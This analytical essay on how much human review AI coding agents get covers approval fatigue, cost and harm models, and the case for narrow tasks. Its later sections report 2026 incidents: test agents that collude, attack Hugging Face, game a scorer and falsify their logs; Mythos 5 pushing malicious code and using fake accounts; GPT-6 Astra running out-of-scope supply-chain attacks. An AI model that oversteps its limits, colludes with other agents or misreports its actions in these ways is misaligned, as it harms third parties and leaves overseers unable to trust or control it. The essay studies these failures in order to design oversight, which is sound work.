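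That may be right, but 91% of turns still had no interruption, and the data can't show how many of those somebody was watching. Users who distrust the agent may also stop using it before their 750th session, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among those who remain even if nobody's habits changed. And since the product then asked for approval by default, some of the increase may only reflect the time people took to change their settings.

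On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The heaviest users widen permissions the most. Either scarce attention or justified trust would explain this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This gave staff good reason to approve less often.

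The evidence from June 2026 points more directly to fatigue. By then a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. The company says that Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted the automatic classifier because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. In that account, people widened permissions to save attention, without first deciding that the agent could be trusted with them.

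Anthropic also reports that business customers who use the classifier submit about 25% more pull requests. Those customers chose to use it and may already have been more active.

### Agents that start their own work

Some developers want to remove people from the specification step as well. Bodkin and colleagues describe a July 2026 post, "Steps of AI Adoption", by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. At step 3, automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive serve as guardrails, and people deal only with exceptions. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by AI systems, and a person's job is to "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4".

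In the model's terms, step 3 removes most of the checking time and step 4 removes most of the specification time. Human minutes per task then approach zero and the ceiling on output disappears, but there is no longer any assurance that a person has judged a particular result. Bodkin and colleagues object that neither step tests whether people understand what the agents produce.

Microsoft's *One function wrote the AI playbook* describes a similar progression. A person first hands over one task or pull request, sets the limits and judges the finished product. Later, one person runs several agents against a shared backlog of work and sees only the exceptions. Both companies behind these progressions sell AI products, and they describe how delegation can expand but do not show that the results stay good.

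An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a small-scale example of this. A member of the Claude Code team had scheduled an agent to find user feedback left unanswered for 24 hours and submit a fix. A colleague who sat down to deal with one such complaint found that the agent had already done it. Each fix is narrow, but no person defined it. The standing instruction is wide because it lets the agent decide what a complaint means and how to resolve it.

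Longer unattended runs may also lower the quality of the work. The developer Armin Ronacher wrote in June 2026 that agents such as Claude Code now work for 30 minutes or more without interruption, where a person would once have been more involved. To his taste, the code is worse than it was the previous autumn. He finds it needlessly complex and full of duplication, with extra machinery to compensate for an unclear design. This is one experienced programmer's judgment, but tests and counts of reverted changes would miss faults of this kind.

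### Longer tasks without broader permissions or freer interpretation

The fixed costs in the model are a reason to make tasks longer, but not to let an agent delete customer records or decide for itself what its instructions mean.

In its February study, Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million agent actions from 1 to 10 on how independently the agent was working and on how much harm a mistake could do. Routine checks of whether a computer system was running scored 8.0 for independence and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for independence and 4.4 for risk. Independence and risk therefore need not go together. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude rated single actions out of context, and some of the riskiest were probably tests rather than real work.

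A person can also give an agent only part of the freedom to interpret a goal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and separated planning decisions, about what to do and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, about how to do it. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Letting an agent choose which files to change gives up much less control than letting it choose the aim.

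The same data show that runs do tend to get longer as the agent gets more freedom. The agent took about 8 actions per instruction when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. But runs were also longer for users whom Claude rated as experts in the subject. They got about 12 actions per instruction, compared with 5 for novices, and one sign of expertise was how precisely they framed their directions. The gap remained after Anthropic accounted for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's occupation. People who know exactly what they want can apparently delegate more at a time without leaving the agent to guess.

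Their agents also produced about five times as much text per instruction, 3,200 words compared with 600. If someone reads all of it, the time to check the work may grow as fast as its length.

Longer runs also create pressure to grant broader permissions. If an agent needs a permission it lacks about once every four hours, at random, an eight-hour overnight run will finish without a stop only about 14% of the time. On the other nights the agent may sit idle until morning, and its owner will be tempted to grant everything in advance. A sandbox avoids the risk of granting everything, but Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

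A team can reduce the pressure to widen an agent's mandate by having the agent set a blocked step aside, continue with the rest and list its requests for the morning. The team can also withhold the one permission that matters most. According to Anthropic's account of its customers, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight to improve evaluation scores, and by morning they return finished pull requests for people to review. The runs are long, but a reviewer still has to approve the agents' changes.

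The goal is harder to keep fixed over a long run because more choices come up that the specification doesn't cover. The person can make these choices beforehand, which lengthens the specification, or answer the agent's questions as they come up, which interrupts her. If she does neither, the agent decides. Asking for a plan before the work starts is a compromise that takes little of her attention, and users seem to read plans more carefully than permission prompts.

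### What people can do instead

Tasks can stay narrow if people spread the fixed time that delegation takes over several tasks, or shorten the part of checking that grows with the amount of work. The table compares ways of getting the same ten hours of work done. The tests in the table take 15 minutes to write, work for all ten tasks, and cut her checking from 6 minutes per hour of work to 1.2.

| Arrangement | Her minutes | Work done per minute of her time |
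|---|---|---|
| Ten separate one-hour tasks | 130 | 4.6 minutes |
| One ten-hour task | 67 | 9.0 minutes |
| Ten similar one-hour tasks under one specification | 67 | 9.0 minutes |
| Ten separate one-hour tasks with shared tests | 97 | 6.2 minutes |
| Ten similar one-hour tasks with one specification and shared tests | 34 | 17.6 minutes |

The last arrangement gives nearly twice the output of one long task, and no agent works for more than an hour. The figures hold only if the tests find the faults she would otherwise have looked for, because she checks less of the work herself.

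#### Tests and proofs

A test can define when a task is finished. *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an agent that receives a specification and, optionally, a set of evaluations, then writes code, tests it and tries again until the work passes. Figma, which makes design software, also writes tests to set the goal before the work begins, according to a conference summary from AI Engineer (2026). It automates recurring checks and keeps human review for whether the software does what people need.

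Writing tests isn't worthwhile for every task. If the 15 minutes of test-writing served only one task, her fixed time would rise from 7 minutes to 22. On a one-hour task her output would fall from 4.6 to 2.6, and the tests would save her time only on tasks longer than about three hours. For short tasks, the tests have to be reusable. A person also has to control them, because an agent that can edit its own tests can pass by weakening them.

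Tests check particular inputs, while a formal proof covers all of them. A small program can verify every step of the proof, however long it is, but the person still has to read the statement the agent proved. If she asks for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that its output is always in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. So she also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Much office work has no statement of this kind, since nobody can write a formula for a clear help page.

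Faster checks also shift the bottleneck to the next slow step. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development, identifies planning, reviewing and releasing as the new bottleneck because they still run at human speed. Its *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes the resulting division of labour at Anthropic, where Claude checks style, bugs and tests, and people review the parts where subject expertise matters. Those parts are likely to take longer to review per line than the ones people handed over.

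#### Rules and batches

Much of a specification repeats from one task to the next. Teams can move the repeated part into a skill, a folder of instructions that an agent reads on every run. GeekWire's *Reimagining operations as loop engineering*, a contributed article, compares skills to a company's written procedures, which remain after the employee who learned the lesson leaves. If a skill cuts specification time from 5 minutes to 2, output on one-hour tasks rises from 4.6 to 6.

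People still have to write the rules, remove outdated ones and notice cases that a rule doesn't fit. A bad rule affects every task that uses it, so a change to a shared rule deserves a closer check than any single result. The GeekWire article also warns of "cognitive surrender", the habit of trusting whatever the system returns because that is easier than questioning it.

Batching requires someone to find tasks that belong together. If the sorting takes a minute per task, output in the example falls from 9.0 to 7.8, still well above 4.6. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, the developer Hashimoto (2026) describes being more selective. Each morning he picks out the issues that an agent will almost certainly solve and has it work through them in the background, one at a time, while he keeps the difficult work for himself. This limits how much he can delegate and requires him to predict well which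 issues are easy. One-off work that is unlike other tasks gains little from rules or batches, so the case for longer tasks remains strongest there.

#### A cap on work admitted to review

A cap limits the work that needs human attention, while the other alternatives try to raise the ceiling. Naito, who showed that extra reviewers only postpone a shortage when the load keeps compounding, proposes a cap for institutions such as patent offices. He would score each application on features that can be counted, such as claims, pages and references, and limit the total score that enters review in a period. Limiting the number of applications isn't enough, because one with 3 claims and 10 pages takes far less work than one with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references. Nobody has to judge the content to compute the score, so scoring doesn't use up the review time the cap is meant to protect.

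Submitters above the cap would need another way to submit. Naito shows that a waiting time tied to the submitter's identity could meet the requirements he sets, but he concedes that it raises ethical problems, including delays for people with urgent cases and errors in estimating the load. In a simulation based on assumed figures, the cap kept load within capacity for a median of three years longer than adding review capacity alone. That advantage disappeared in most simulated cases if the effect on load faded within about six years. He presents the cap as a way to gain time.

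Simple limits on submissions already exist. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Ronacher's *The Final Bottleneck* describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people who are not yet trusted. He says the choice is either to throttle submissions or to give in and have machines review code before any person sees it.

A company can cap its own agents more easily than a patent office can cap applicants. A reviewer who has 360 minutes a day and needs 13 minutes per task would allow at most 27 new tasks a day. She has to choose which 27, and the rest wait or never get done. That may matter little for low-value work, but the cap puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors accept unchecked results. The company is more likely to keep the cap if its competitors face the same limit or have to pay for the damage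 their unchecked work causes.

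## Many lightly checked narrow tasks or a few closely checked broad ones

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for checking. She could give 1,000 narrow tasks about 22 seconds each, or ten broad mandates 36 minutes each. Each mandate covers as much work as 100 of the narrow tasks, so output is the same either way, and the choice depends on how much harm gets past her. (Worked figures in this section are illustrative unless the text names a source.)

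The comparison leaves out the time needed to specify the tasks. Writing 1,000 separate specifications at 5 minutes each would take 83 hours, so the narrow design is realistic only where a few instructions cover all the tasks.

### Expected harm under each design

Expected harm is the number of escaped errors multiplied by H, the harm that each one does. With N tasks, and p and d again standing for the fault rate and the detection rate,

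expected harm = N × p × (1 − d) × H

Suppose 1% of narrow tasks go wrong and each escaped fault does one unit of harm. In 22 seconds she catches 15% of the faults, a low rate, as might be expected from a rushed reviewer. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.85, or 8.5 units a day. Suppose 10% of broad mandates go wrong, each escaped fault does H units of harm, and she catches 70% of the faults in 36 minutes. The expected harm is 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 × H, or 0.3H. The two harms are equal when H is 8.5/0.3, or about 28.

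The broad design is therefore worse only if a broad fault does more damage than 28 narrow ones. An agent that misreads its goal and gets all 100 pieces of a mandate wrong does 100 units of harm, which brings the daily average to 30. If it gets only one piece wrong, H is 1 and the average is 0.3. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Broad design is worse if a broad fault costs more than |
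|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Narrow fault rate 0.5% instead of 1% | 14 |
| Narrow fault rate 2% | 57 |
| Broad fault rate 5% instead of 10% | 57 |
| Broad fault rate 20% | 14 |
| She catches no narrow faults instead of 15% | 33 |
| She catches 50% of narrow faults | 17 |
| She catches 50% of broad faults instead of 70% | 17 |
| She catches 90% of broad faults | 85 |

Doubling the harm of each narrow fault doubles the threshold to 57.

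The 10% fault rate favors the broad design. If an agent on a broad mandate got each of the 100 pieces wrong 1% of the time, independently, 63% of mandates would contain at least one fault, and the threshold would fall to about 4.5. But those faults would mostly be local slips, which do about as much harm as slips in narrow tasks, so the 10% makes more sense as the rate of serious misunderstandings.

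Her six hours on narrow tasks prevent only 1.5 of the 10 units of harm that would get through each day if she did nothing. The same hours on broad mandates prevent 0.7H, or nearly 20 units at the threshold. So where the narrow design is safe, the reason is that each fault is small; the 22-second checks contribute very little.

### Rare, very large harms

Suppose that one narrow fault in 1,000 causes 10,000 units of harm, perhaps because an agent deletes a customer's records. The average harm per fault rises from 1 to 11, and the daily total from 8.5 to about 94. She would miss such a fault about once in 118 working days. If she measured the harm over 50 days, she would have a 65% chance of seeing none of these faults, in which case her estimate would be too low by a factor of eleven.

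Broad mandates can also lead to rare disasters. If a broad fault usually costs 20 units but one in 100 costs 10,000, the daily harm rises from 6 units to about 36. The broad design is then worse than narrow tasks that cannot cause a disaster (8.5) but better than narrow tasks that can (94). The most important factor is whether anything prevents a single task from doing 10,000 units of damage. Checking results cannot settle that in a reasonable time because such faults are so rare.

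The average is the wrong measure for a loss that would close the company, because the company would have no later gains to offset it.

### The case for narrow tasks

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for dividing AI work into limited tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get everything they want from highly capable AI through many services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. Developing new services would be another bounded job, and no single system would need to pursue long-term goals of its own.

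Limits on permissions and time keep H down even when nobody checks the work. If each refund agent can pay only one customer, and at most $50, then 1,000 of these agents can lose at most $50,000 in a day. An agent with access to the company's account and an instruction to clear the refund backlog could lose the whole balance.

Errors in separate tasks also tend not to spread. A wrong help page doesn't make the next page wrong, whereas an agent that misunderstands a product at the start of a long job carries the misunderstanding through the rest. A manager can stop narrow work piece by piece, halting refunds in one country if they look odd and leaving the others running. Halting a broad mandate halfway may waste dozens of tasks' worth of work, which gives her a reason to let it continue.

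Drexler expected the objection that AI systems might work together against their users. He thought people could prevent this by using systems with different training and knowledge, restricting communication between them and giving them no lasting memory of one another. His later *The Open Agency Model* (2023) applies the same division to large jobs. Some systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose, and other systems carry out steps with fixed budgets. A person still makes the broad decision, but she has to understand the plan well enough to choose.

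### Harm that no single check can find

Suppose the help-page editor tells agents to shorten 50 pages by cutting anything that another page already explains. Forty of the pages explain refunds, and each agent cuts that passage from its own page because other pages cover it. Afterwards no page explains refunds, but a reviewer checking each page against the instruction would approve all 40 because every change followed it. A reviewer who spent 36 minutes on the whole site would have a good chance of noticing the missing explanation.

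In the formula, this adds a term to the narrow design that doesn't depend on p or d, since none of the 40 results is faulty by itself. She can reduce that term by spending 36 of her 360 minutes checking the combined result, which leaves 19 seconds for each narrow task instead of 22. If detection falls in proportion, from 15% to 13.5%, escaped faults do 0.15 units more harm a day. Checking the combined result is worth the time if it prevents one 50-unit problem every 300 working days.

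Interactions between agents can do harm too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It lists conditions that make them more likely, including network effects, selection pressures, agents' lack of information about one another and "emergent agency", in which a group of agents has goals or abilities that none of its members has alone. One of its examples of collusion is algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations. Setting one station's prices is a narrow task, and someone who checked only those prices would have little reason to object. Later work such as *Colosseum* (2026) has begun to audit groups of cooperating agents for collusion.

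Using the same model for every task adds another danger, because one fault can repeat across all of them. Suppose all 1,000 tasks fail in the same way on one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The average is still 10 faults a day, so the formula gives the same expected harm. But a company that can apologise for 10 wrong refunds may not have the cash or staff to handle 1,000. If harm grows with the square of the number of daily faults, the bad day does 100 times as much harm as 100 days with 10 faults each do together.

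Repeated faults are easier to notice, which partly makes up for this. If she catches 15% of faults and her checks are independent, she has a 96% chance of spotting the problem within the first 20 tasks, or about seven minutes, and can stop the rest. But if the faulty work reads well, her checks are not independent, because she will miss the fault for the same reason every time. The same problem arises when an AI reviewer's errors are correlated with the agents' errors.

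### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills. Each had one exercise: break into a particular piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a string of text as proof. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, and nobody had asked them to work on a larger project. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts developers' AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

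Many of these agents had impossible exercises, because the designers had included some weaknesses that no one could exploit. The agents started looking for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined anyway, partly because they expected the research to help the group and partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

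The expected-harm formula treats the tasks as independent, but these were not. When the attack began, 533 agents had been in contact with the others for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon took part. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own exercises so that the group could learn something. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The harm one agent could do therefore depended on how many others it could reach.

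Ending the agents' runs limited the attack. Activity dropped sharply once many runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that METR identified. But time limits on individual agents do not end a project if the agents can leave messages for their successors. Earlier in the week, an agent with the same exercise as the message board's founder received a file of the founder's research and then coordinated much of the group's work. The agents had shared storage, open communication and a common aim, the conditions Drexler wanted people to prevent.

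Close checks would probably have revealed the activity, since the agents described it openly in their reasoning, but finding it early would have taken far more checks than finding it late. A few hours after the first message, about 50 agents had joined the board. If 20,000 were running, a reviewer would have had to read about 1,200 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of including one from those 50. Once 700 were attacking Hugging Face, 85 transcripts would have been enough. Checking only whether each agent had returned the right string would have revealed nothing at either time.

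Watching the shared system for communication might have been a less laborious check than reading what individual agents did. METR notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

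Even the investigation was hard to do by hand, because METR received about 1,300 transcripts. Reviewing them at 36 minutes each would have taken 780 hours, or 130 of the reviewer's six-hour days, and three investigators had six days on the premises. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The logs were not fully trustworthy either, because in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. All the falsifications METR saw were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones.

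This is strong evidence that giving an agent a narrow assignment does not ensure that it stays within it, but the case was unusual. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, the agents were supposed to hack something, and a persistent research model did most of the work. An agent that corrects help pages has less reason to look for a way around its task. Most of the agents launched also never joined the message board, although it is unclear how many would have joined if they had found it.

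### When the UK's institute counted actions out of scope

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar problem in the same month. AISI found 19 actions outside the scope it had set in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. Most came from a sustained effort by one agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

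Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). With so few runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify how agents could use the open internet. AISI lists that omission among the possible causes of the overstepping.

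Some overstepping might therefore have come from a poor specification, but AISI's next test suggests that a better one helps only up to a point. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested the model in hacking exercises where another AI system simulated everything the model could reach. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) measures how often the model attacked software outside its exercise by planting malicious code that other people would install. The table gives the rates from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

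| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. If this happened in even 1% of tasks, running 1,000 narrow tasks a day would lead to ten attacks a day.

AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking by the model, so the rates measure what Astra attempts, not what a customer would experience. The model may also have noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra took fewer destructive or unauthorised actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own browsing and workplace tests. Both results can be true, because a model can respect limits in office work and ignore them when it is trying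 to win a hacking exercise. OpenAI cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

The possibility that a model thinks its targets are simulated is a weaker excuse than it seems. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, and a reviewer with 22 seconds is most likely to accept one.

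How well an agent stays within its assignment also depends on the model. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the original transcript from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Mythos 5 had written that transcript, which had led to an attack, so 83% does not predict how often it would attack from a fresh start. Yet the gap between models is large enough that a company could reduce harm more by choosing a different model than by making its tasks smaller.

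### Narrow permissions with a broad goal

An agent can have a broad goal without broad permissions. The editor could ask an agent to make the whole help site easier to use but let it work only on a copy, which she publishes after her 36-minute check. If this reduces the harm done by an escaped broad fault from 100 units to 20, the expected harm falls from 30 to 6, below the narrow design's 8.5. She gives up some speed, and the agent can't learn from how customers respond to its changes.

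She can also split the 36 minutes across several checks. If a fault arises at a random point in the job and she checks only at the end, on average half of the work comes after the fault and may have to be redone. With four evenly spaced checks of 9 minutes each, that share falls to an eighth. But if she needs 2 minutes at each check to remember where the job stood, four checks leave 28 minutes for examining the work, compared with 34 for a single check.

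Narrow permissions lose their advantage if the agent can act outside them. Suppose a fault that crosses the boundary does 10,000 units of damage. Ten mandates a day then stay below 8.5 units only if fewer than about one escaped fault in 1,200 crosses it. Boundaries that held for older models may not hold that reliably for newer ones. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to manage it. The versions AISI tested lacked the guardrails of the public ones.

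Narrow tasks also rely on a boundary. If every hour of agent work carries the same chance of a breach, 1,000 narrow tasks and ten broad mandates of the same total length lead to the same number of attempted breaches. Close checks then stop more of them than light checks do, provided they happen before the damage. The narrow design does better only if short runs are less likely to breach per hour.

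Agents that keep trying after honest methods run out may be the most dangerous kind. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had exercises they could not complete, and Kumari reports that Mythos 5 went after the real project once its first attempts had failed. A time limit, with an accepted way to report failure, would address this persistence directly, for broad goals as well as narrow ones.

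### Attention by reversibility and stakes

So far the reviewer has given every task the same amount of time. Suppose instead that 950 of the 1,000 narrow tasks are easy to fix and cause 1 unit of harm when they go wrong, while the other 50 are hard to undo and cause 100 units. One in 100 of each kind is faulty. If she spends 22 seconds on each task, the faults she misses cause about 51 units of harm a day, including 42.5 from the 50 hard-to-undo tasks. If she instead spends 7 minutes on each of those 50 and catches 80% of their faults, she uses 350 minutes and has no time to check the other 950, but the harm falls to 19.5 units.

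This works because a mistake would do serious harm in only a few tasks. If irreversible tasks were as rare in her work as irreversible actions were in Anthropic's February study, about eight of her 1,000 daily tasks would be irreversible, and she could check those carefully in an hour.

Reversible harm still depends on how soon someone notices it. Let u be the cost of undoing a mistake, r the damage it does each day and t the days until somebody finds it. The harm is

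u + r × t

A wrong price on a help page might take $5 to correct and cost $20 a day in complaints, for a total of $25 if someone finds it the next day and $1,205 if they find it after 60 days. If an agent sends an email containing a customer's private details, most of the harm happens immediately, so finding the mistake early helps little. Reversible actions therefore need a check soon afterwards, and irreversible ones need a check beforehand.

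| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Check a sample later, such as wording changes | Set fixed limits and an automatic check before the action, such as routine emails |
| High cost | Let it go ahead and monitor closely, such as price changes on a live site | Have a person approve it first, such as deleting records or large payments |

Many small actions can add up to a large one, so the totals need limits as well. A cap of $50 per refund does little to limit losses if an agent can refund the same customer 500 times.

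The 2026 incidents show a weakness in sorting by task. A security exercise in a closed environment would have been classed as "easy to undo", but the harm came from actions that were not part of the exercise. Attention therefore has to follow what the agent does. Software can check each action before it takes effect, as AI reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI already do for some actions, and hold any action that reaches outside the assigned systems until a person decides whether to allow it.

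When an agent asks for permission, someone has to answer. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. If no person is available, it is safer for the automatic reply to refuse requests for irreversible actions.
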